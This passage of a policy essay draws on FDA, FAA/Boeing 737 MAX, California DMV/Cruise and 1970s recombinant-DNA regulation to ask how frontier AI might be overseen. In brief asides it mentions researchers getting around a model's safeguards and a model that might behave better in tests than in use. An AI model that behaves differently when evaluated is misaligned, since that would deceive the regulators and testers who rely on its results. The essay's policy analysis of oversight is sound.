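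Developers can measure some AI failures within days. When Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, Anthropic could train a new filter and count how often it blocked the method, much as a regulator can check an antibody test on known samples. But if a model gave decisive help with a serious attack once in every 10 million conversations, testers sampling at random would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Searching deliberately for dangerous answers is much quicker, but testers then mostly find the dangers they thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in use.

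AI regulators could use stand-ins for harm, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. Drug regulators routinely do this, approving some cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. But stand-ins can mislead. In March 2020 the agency reasoned that hydroxychloroquine reduced the virus and so would probably help patients, and later trials supported neither claim.

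A government could withdraw a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but not one whose weights anyone can download. The US government forced Fable off the market within three days of its release, faster than the FDA acted on any of its three errors. But the government lacked the FDA's procedure, which includes a permission with stated conditions, public criteria for revoking it, and a duty to explain. The June 2026 order on frontier models avoided creating any such permission.

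Reporting could work better for AI than it did for hydroxychloroquine. Busy hospital doctors had to fill in a form for each patient, whereas the developer of a closed model can automatically record how people use it. The regulator would still have to make sure the reports arrived, and regulators often fail to do this even for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

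Expert staff with a reputation worth protecting would take the longest to acquire. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while the AI Office's safety team had 38 people in 2026. The FDA's authority grew over decades. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs only after companies had begun selling them. Congress began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof that a drug works in 1962.

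Carpenter and Ezell favour learning by experiment, but they accept that this is dangerous when the worst harms are hard to escape. The emergency procedure is a poor model for those cases. The FDA could accept weak evidence for hydroxychloroquine because patients were dying, no approved treatment existed, and doctors had known the drug's side effects for decades. A company releasing a new frontier model can seldom claim any of that. So a government that copied the revocable permission would have little reason to copy the lower standard of evidence too.

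## Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX: checking delegated to the manufacturer

The FDA found the flaw in its reasoning about hydroxychloroquine because it employed pharmacologists who could check that reasoning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether American aircraft are safe to fly, has far fewer engineers than the companies it regulates, so it lets some of those companies' employees do much of its checking. Handing part of a regulator's work to the regulated company or a private body is called delegation. For decades, the safety record under this arrangement was very good. Then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

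### How a company's employees certify its aircraft

A new airliner needs three main approvals. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the safety rules, and a production certificate confirms that the factory can build the design reliably. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate. The manufacturer has to show that it complies, and the FAA has to determine that it does.

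Congress allows the FAA to delegate this finding to qualified private people, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. The main account of the current system is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Under a programme that began in 2005, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees. These employees, whom the FAA called authorised representatives in the MAX years, test and inspect on the agency's behalf. FAA staff then review their work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, before the agency issues a certificate. The FAA is supposed to delegate routine items and keep anything new or critical to safety.

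Delegation saves time and money, but the best argument for it is the manufacturer's expertise. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that favours delegation, estimates that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing at least 40,000 engineers. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. By then, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Better engines and training also contributed, so the record doesn't prove that delegation is safe, but it shows that flying can be very safe even with heavy delegation.

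Before the 2005 programme, the FAA appointed engineers individually as its representatives, and each had a contact at the agency. Under the programme, Boeing appointed and managed its own unit of about 1,500, and Boeing managers and advisers handled most of the unit's communication with the FAA. This spared the agency many routine enquiries, but it also meant that engineers usually raised doubts with Boeing first.

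### How MCAS escaped full review

Boeing designed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus. Its engines were larger than the previous 737's and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down when the aircraft meets the air at too steep an angle. The MAX had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down in normal flight.

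Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 would not need simulator training to fly the MAX. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA had required the training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

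In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed with the plan. Boeing later told the committee that those present had only decided to keep using the name MCAS, but the minutes limit that name to internal use.

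The FAA at first kept the safety documents for MCAS under its own review, then delegated them to Boeing. Across the project, the agency had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

Boeing changed MCAS after assessing its hazards. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let the system move the aircraft's stabiliser, the tail surface that controls pitch, more powerfully at low speed. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

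Several engineers did raise concerns. In December 2015 one representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot struggled against repeated activations, a representative raised the risk of false sensor readings, and another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", although he added that a pilot fighting the system could leave the aircraft badly out of trim. Boeing made small adjustments and concluded that the aircraft met its requirements. Nobody passed these concerns to the FAA.

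| What Boeing knew | When | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" | November 2012 | The committee found no sign that Boeing told the agency before the crashes |
| The redesign had made MCAS more powerful | March 2016 | FAA test pilots knew, but the offices handling certification and training learned only after the first crash |
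| Repeated activations and false readings worried its own engineers | June 2016 | Boeing did not pass on the concerns |
| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet | August 2017 | Boeing disclosed it after the first crash |

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. Boeing's 10-second result undermined this central assumption of its safety case and appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four representatives knew about it. Boeing said that it had no duty to share those documents, and the committee accepted this claim.

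Even Michael Teal, the manager responsible for approving the redesign, told investigators that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

### Two crashes and a grounding

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia. It gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to switch off the power to the stabiliser, which saved the aircraft. According to the Indonesian accident investigation cited by the committee, the captain later reported several warnings but did not mention the switches that had solved the problem.

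The next crew flew the same aircraft on 29 October without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, and Ethiopia's interim accident report found that MCAS activated four times in the six-minute flight. All 157 people on board died. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March, 135 days after the Lion Air crash.

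The FAA had strong evidence of the danger well before the crash in Ethiopia. In December 2018 Boeing told the agency that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. That month the FAA also estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes in its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software.

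If the fleet flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would average one every two years, which implies about a one-in-five chance of another crash during the five-month wait. The early risk should have been lower because Boeing had built only part of the fleet, and this may have made the wait seem tolerable. But American airlines had lost one passenger in about 90 million flights, so even a one-in-fifty chance of a crash would have been extraordinarily high.

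The Lion Air crash did not lead to a grounding partly because it was easy to blame on the airline. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the crew of the previous flight had survived the same malfunction. The two pilots who died, however, had each flown Boeing 737s for more than 4,000 hours. The FAA also lacked Boeing's test results, which would have made it much harder to expect pilots to rescue the aircraft.

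The warnings to pilots were also poor. Boeing and the FAA issued advisories within days, but neither advisory named MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked.

Finally, the FAA required more evidence before grounding the aircraft but none for letting it keep flying. Its officials repeatedly said they lacked the data to justify a grounding. Once the agency itself had estimated that there would be more crashes, it should have required evidence that the aircraft was safe to keep flying. A grounding would have cost airlines and Boeing a great deal of money, but they could have recovered from it.

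### Capture or lack of capacity

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the FAA's weak oversight on "regulatory capture". The charge came from one party's staff, and the evidence only partly supports it.

Much of the evidence suggests that the FAA lacked the capacity to oversee Boeing. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA office responsible had 24 engineers, six of them senior, or about one engineer for every 63 Boeing representatives. It had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to showing up to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The Transportation Department's inspector general had found in 2015 that the FAA had no sound method for deciding how many people this oversight needed, and that the oversight often identified paperwork errors instead of dangerous systems. FAA offices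 also failed to share information with one another, including about the MCAS redesign.

Other evidence fits regulatory capture better. FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on how to protect the MAX's rudder cables and how to protect the 787, another Boeing airliner, from lightning. In a 2020 staff survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure, for example from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of invited staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

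The FAA also punished Boeing lightly. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle two enforcement cases and 11 further investigations, and faced up to $24 million more if it failed to meet the settlement's terms. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the additional penalties.

Industry also helped shape the delegation system. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with companies on reforming certification. FAA manager Ali Bahrami co-chaired the resulting advisory committee with a Boeing employee, and the FAA expanded delegation partly on the committee's advice. When the investigators interviewed Bahrami in December 2019, he was the agency's head of aviation safety, and he told them he did not know the details of the estimate of 15 crashes.

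Boeing deliberately played down MCAS, which meets the requirement of intent in Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. But it succeeded by keeping the FAA ignorant, and officials can't choose to ignore a danger they don't know about. The rudder and lightning decisions come closer to capture, because FAA managers had heard their own experts' warnings. The failure to ground the MAX after December 2018 is harder to classify, because officials knew enough to act but no document shows that Boeing talked them out of it.

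Lack of capacity seems the better explanation for how MCAS got through certification, though regulatory capture seems to explain some of the other decisions better. Each makes the other worse, since an agency with few engineers has to trust the company, and managers who defer to the company give good engineers a reason to leave.

### The repair of delegation

Boeing responded to the House investigation by saying it had "learned many hard lessons", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company representative individually, and it cannot delegate the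 assessment of a critical system until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. The law also bars a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with the representatives' work.

These changes count as a correction because each one addresses a failure that investigators had documented. The evidence came from two fatal crashes, although Boeing's simulator tests had produced some of it six years before the first one.

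The FAA had also taken back one of Boeing's delegated tasks. From November 2019, FAA inspectors issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, and from February 2022 they did the same for the 787, which had production defects. View from the Wing reports that officials tried to return the task to Boeing in August 2023. The inspector general later found that the officials had no objective criteria, that problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the decision on the 787 was based on three inspections.

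In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place had been missing. FAA inspectors were signing the final certificate for every new MAX by then, but this had not prevented the error. The panel sits behind the cabin wall, so a check of the finished aircraft would be unlikely to reveal a missing bolt.

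The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. This was a sensible way to limit the damage while the agency looked for the cause, and it gave Boeing a strong reason to improve. The cap had risen to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

The agency then returned the power to issue airworthiness certificates to Boeing much more carefully than it had planned to in 2023. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. In February 2026 the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, still thought Boeing had more to do, according to Lee (2026) of Bloomberg. On 17 July the FAA (2026) announced that findings over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. Boeing has issued them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft since 20 July.

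Alternating weeks was a good test because the same factory was producing the same aircraft under two sets of checkers. But Boeing's staff knew that the agency was comparing them, and the results would still match if both sides missed the same hidden defects. The decision also helps Boeing deliver more aircraft (Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026), so the company had a strong commercial interest in the outcome. Still, the FAA loosened its rule on published grounds and kept its audits and inspections. It had argued in 2025 that inspectors freed from final paperwork could watch critical stages of assembly, where someone might have noticed the missing bolts.

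The FAA has kept closer control over design approval. On 3 August the FAA (2026) certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, after almost ten years. It had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots respond to warnings, the areas where it had missed the problems with MCAS. It is unclear how much of the delay came from stricter review and how much from Boeing's design problems.

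### What AI developers share with Boeing

Frontier AI developers also test their own products and know far more about them than any government. Under the White House Accord, they will choose and pay their external auditors. Boeing's experience suggests that this will put pressure on the auditors. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An outside auditor is more independent than an employee, but only six companies signed the Accord, so an auditor that offends one of them could lose a large share of its business. Some proposals would license auditors, which might help if the licence depended on the government's opinion of their work and not the client's.

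AI companies could also repeat Boeing's mistake with the redesign by testing one version of a model and then releasing another that they have trained further or connected to new tools. Developers would need to tell the regulator about such changes, and the regulator would need the power to reopen the assessment. Reporting duties would also need to be broad. Boeing broke no disclosure rule when it withheld its most important test result, and California's SB 53 similarly did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

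The comparison with frontier AI is limited because the US government does not certify frontier models. The FAA delegated its own work to Boeing, which could not sell an aircraft without a certificate, and the agency could take a task back in 2019 and return it in 2026. A developer that tests its own frontier model is not doing the government's work, so the government has no task to take back. It would first have to create an approval requirement like the one aviation has had for decades.

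Evidence is also harder to get for AI than for aviation. Aviation has detailed standards, such as the four-second reaction time, that let an outsider see when a test result is alarming. Airliner crashes are impossible to hide, and investigators can recover flight recorders and compare one crash with another. AI developers, by contrast, sometimes do not know what their agents have done.

AI governance could more easily copy aviation's overlapping national regulators. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did, which left the American agency nearly alone in letting it fly. The EU's AI Office could likewise act against an American model that the US government had cleared, if it had its own test results and did not rely on the developer's.

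## Driverless cars in California: permits that can be withdrawn

Boeing broke no disclosure rule when it kept its most alarming simulator result from the FAA. A driverless-car company that did the same in California could lose its permit, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend a company for misrepresenting safety information. In October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), 22 days after one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street.

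### Two state permits and a federal duty to report

The DMV lets a company onto the road in stages. The company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply to use them commercially. To run a taxi service, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which has its own permits for carrying passengers and charging them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, does not license driverless cars. It investigates defects and can order recalls, but for years it heard about crashes late and unevenly, according to Ballard Spahr (2023). In June 2021 it ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and to report serious ones within a day (first version of the order, described in Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle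 Crash Reporting*, 2021). The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person watches the road. NHTSA could issue it quickly because an existing law let the agency demand answers from companies.

### The expansion and the collision

In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had asked the commission to make the companies meet safety requirements first (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Later that month a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV halved the company's San Francisco fleet of 300 driverless cars (NACS, *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco*, 2023).

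The main account of what happened next is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned with GM and filed with the CPUC. The software engineer Dan Luu published detailed notes on it. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then began a post-collision routine for pulling over, and the car drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath. The routine allowed up to 100 feet, but the car stopped early because one wheel was spinning against her leg, which the software misidentified as a faulty speed sensor.

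### What Cruise showed and what it left out

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day. Its leaders were preoccupied with press reports that blamed their car for the first collision, and the video they gave journalists stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman.

In the meetings with NHTSA and the DMV, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging. They planned to let the "video speak for itself" and never mentioned the dragging aloud. The internet connection was poor, and in the NHTSA meeting the picture froze or went black at important moments. City police, fire and transit officials saw the same video that afternoon without interruptions and immediately asked about the dragging.

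Cruise's one-day written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. So did its ten-day report, because nobody had told the paralegal who filed it to include the dragging. On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer said no.

Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October. The DMV asked for a more complete video on 10 October and received it on 13 October. On 16 October the agency told Cruise that it did not believe it had seen the whole video at the first meeting, and on 24 October it suspended the company's driverless permits.

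Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging by showing the video, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators. This is a generous reading from a firm that Cruise was paying. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and could not establish which video the DMV had seen.

### Why three weeks were enough

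The DMV did not have to settle that dispute. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four grounds, and one is that a manufacturer "has misrepresented any information related to safety", which does not mention intent. Cruise accepted that its staff had not explained the dragging, so the DMV had a strong case even if everyone at Cruise had meant well.

The other three grounds concerned danger to the public, and together let the DMV act at once. The suspension had no end date. Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could resume driverless operation, which put the burden of proof on the company. After the Lion Air crash, by contrast, the FAA had waited for proof that the 737 MAX was unsafe. The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, so the company could continue working on the problem.

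The facts were also easy to check. The car had recorded the collision, firefighters had freed the woman from under it, and there was a trail of blood on the road. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Because Cruise was dealing with several agencies, showing the video clearly to one of them was enough to expose what it had left out when talking to the others.

Three weeks was still longer than necessary. Cruise had the full video by the morning of 3 October, but the DMV did not get it until 10 days later. Meanwhile, the fleet kept driving with the same pull-over routine. The DMV then took another 11 days to act. If Cruise had been candid, the department could have limited the fleet that week, as it had in August.

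The DMV applied conditions that Cruise had accepted with its permit. It did not change any rules, so the company had no draft rule to lobby against.

### The penalties and the end of the service

On 2 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and filed a 30-day report that finally described the dragging. Vogt resigned that month, and in December the company announced it would lay off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

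The federal penalties came much later and were small. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and it paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. GM had lost nearly $6 billion on Cruise between the end of 2019 and late 2023 (Fortune, 2023), so fines totalling $2 million would hardly have changed Cruise's behaviour. Losing the permit cost Cruise far more, because it could not earn fares without one.

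GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The suspension was therefore not the only reason for GM's decision, but by then Cruise had gone more than a year without a driverless service in San Francisco while Waymo grew.

### The federal order loosened

NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order in April 2025, effective that June. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current duties, and the agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* compare them with the old ones.

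| Subject | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update the next month if important facts change |
| Minor crashes of driverless cars | All reported | Reported if damage exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car hit something |
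| Car with driver assistance towed away | Reported | Reported only if the crash meets another test, such as an injury |
| Several companies responsible for one car | Each reports | One report is enough unless another company knows something different |

Companies had wanted something like this for years, complaining that the one-day deadline kept staff on call at weekends and led to inaccurate reports. NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would help companies "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025)). Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) cites a Reuters story that one of Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing the order entirely. Tesla, whose chief executive Elon Musk was then one of Trump's main backers, also opposed the order.

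NHTSA's own reasons were better. Its staff often did not follow up a one-day report for several days, and they had learned from thousands of reports that minor bumps seldom led to an investigation. Colorado's legislators never had this kind of evidence from running a rule, and most of NHTSA's changes look to me like a correction.

NHTSA also argues, less convincingly, that the formal report can wait because most companies contact it directly after a serious crash. Cruise contacted NHTSA the next morning but failed to mention the dragging. The old deadline had not helped either, since Cruise met it with an incomplete report. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 7 October, the day after Forbes published the story, when the omission would have been much harder to defend.

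In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the order for three more years. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wanted the order to stop covering driver assistance and minor crashes and to bar states from requiring separate reports. NHTSA estimated that reporting would take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, at a labour cost of about $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 for each of the 110 companies. The Alliance replied that the cost is higher because carmakers must examine every crash they hear about to see whether it has to be reported. This is probably right, but the Alliance gave no total of its own.

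NHTSA kept driver assistance systems in the order because reports on those systems had informed numerous investigations. It also rejected proposals for stricter reporting, including independent verification and data on each fleet's mileage (NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026)). It says it checks for missing reports against police records, news stories and consumer complaints. Without mileage, though, nobody can tell from the federal data alone whether one company's cars crash more often than another's.

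### California's newer rules

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that require companies to report mileage, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now complete 50,000 test miles at each stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and present a structured argument that its cars are safe. While the rules tightened some restrictions, they also allowed trucks, which were previously banned.

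The required 50,000 miles of testing would almost certainly have missed the problem at Cruise, which had driven more than 5 million miles before the October crash, its first to injure a pedestrian. California therefore still depends on catching dangers after the cars are in service.

The DMV now has explicit power to limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather. This is useful because an agency that can only impose a total ban may hesitate until the evidence is overwhelming, while a limit on night driving, for example, is easier to justify early and easier to lift. Police can also send the manufacturer a notice when a car with no driver breaks a traffic law. *Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery* (Garcia, 2026) gives 1 July as the start date for this process.

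Writing these rules took much longer than suspending Cruise. The collision with the fire engine happened in August 2023, but the rule that lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area within two minutes came 32 months later. In July 2026 NHTSA's head still complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). By then, federal officials were working on their own requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

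NHTSA also wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. A single reporting form would save companies work, and the public would lose little. The public would lose much more if federal rules replaced the state permits, because NHTSA has no equivalent permit to suspend.

### Waymo's record

Waymo kept its permits when Cruise lost theirs, and Waymo's service grew. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Such crashes are rare, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. Waymo also chose the method of comparison, but outsiders can check its crashes against the federal reports. They can't check most AI developers' safety claims in a similar way.

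Waymo has recalled its software several times. It did so in 2024 after two of its cars hit the same pickup as it was being towed, and again after a car drove into a utility pole. In 2025 it issued recalls over collisions with gates and chains, and over cars that passed stopped school buses. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded some of the school bus violations, so the evidence for them did not depend on Waymo.

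This record shows that a regulator can suspend one company without stopping an industry. Waymo might have driven just as safely without the permits, so the record does not prove that they made it careful.

### Streets and data centres

NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year from driverless systems, enough to show patterns that a single crash would not. The worst harms from frontier AI may be too rare to show such patterns, and they are easier to hide than a car dragging somebody along a street. A late suspension also does more damage when the harm can spread. Cruise's cars could have injured more people in the three weeks before the suspension, but each car could injure only people near it.

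The United States has no permit of this kind for frontier models. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 resembled one stage of California's permit process, but the government had published no conditions for moving to the next stage.

The rule against misrepresentation would be the easiest part to copy, because the regulator only has to show that what a company said differs from what the company knew, and does not have to measure a rare danger. To show this, the regulator needs sources other than the company, as the DMV had. For a frontier model, those would probably have to be whistleblowers, outside testers and the victims of an attack.

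## Genetic engineering from 1974: strict rules loosened as evidence arrived

California's regulators learned of the flaw in Cruise's software only after a car had dragged a woman along a street. In the 1970s, by contrast, American biologists restricted genetic engineering before anyone had seen it do harm, and by 1982 the government had lifted most of the restrictions.

### What the scientists feared

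Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. For example, they use enzymes to cut out a frog gene and join it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the frog gene as it multiplies. In 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford, proposed using this method to make human hormones in bacteria, according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

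Scientists mostly used *E. coli*, a bacterium they knew well, but some strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. In 1971 Janet Mertz, from the laboratory of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Mertz gave up the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first but later agreed to wait.

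In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Several of them were leading the research, so they were also postponing their own work. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium.

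Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled that a colleague suspected the Americans would go on exploiting their early results while the moratorium kept others out (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). Stanford did apply for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the moratorium. They agreed that most research could resume with safeguards, but that some experiments were still too dangerous. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that protection should be "greater at the beginning" and change as scientists learned more. The participants expected to revise their risk ratings "upward or downward". They also asked for research on whether bacteria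 used in the laboratory could survive outside it, a question molecular biologists seldom studied.

### How the 1976 guidelines worked

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American research of this kind, issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced. Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, explains the guidelines in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977).

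The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels. A P1 laboratory needed only ordinary good practice, and P2 added a few precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets. A P3 laboratory had lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so air flowed inwards. P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving.

Biological containment relied on bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The EK1 level used K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that seldom settles in the human gut. For EK2, scientists altered K-12 so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 used EK2 strains that had also passed tests in animals.

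If a technician accidentally swallowed 1,000 EK2 bacteria, the chance that any would survive would be about one in 100,000, given a survival rate of one in 100 million. But ten litres of dense culture can hold roughly 10^13 bacteria, so about 100,000 would survive a spill. This helps to explain why the guidelines limited cultures that made harmful products to ten litres.

Each experiment needed a level of each kind, depending mainly on where the DNA came from. Scientists working with unsorted fragments of bird DNA needed P3 and EK2. If they first purified a single fragment and showed it was harmless, they could lower either level by one step. Primate DNA might contain viruses that infect people, so it required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. Nobody had an approved EK3 strain in January 1977, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do this work.

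The guidelines banned some experiments, including any that used DNA from the most dangerous germs, transferred genes for powerful toxins, or released altered organisms into the environment. An advisory committee could recommend changes, but the NIH director made the decision.

### The first correction

The guidelines promised a review at least once a year but set out no procedure for revising them. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who had issued them, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revising. He says the scientists who drafted them should have consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic. The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, about two years after the need became clear.

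Most of the evidence for the revision came from two meetings. In June 1977 scientists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12 and similar bacteria. In January 1978 virologists met at Ascot in England and concluded that putting a virus's DNA into bacteria was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself, which laboratories already did, and was usually safer. The virologists' reasoning was sound, but their conclusion was still a matter of expert judgement.

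European scientists had already run an experiment to test the danger directly, but its results came only after the revision.

They measured how well recombinant molecules containing DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, could infect mouse cells. None was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so.

Scientists also lobbied hard for looser rules. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading researchers, helped arrange the Ascot meeting. At an NIH hearing in December 1977, EMBO's executive secretary, John Tooze, said the American rules were too strict. The *New York Times* reported that European scientists were already doing experiments that Americans could not. Fear of falling behind probably made the NIH more willing to listen, but the polyoma results later supported what the lobbyists had said. Loosening the rules was therefore a correction,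 even though the scientists who wanted it stood to benefit.

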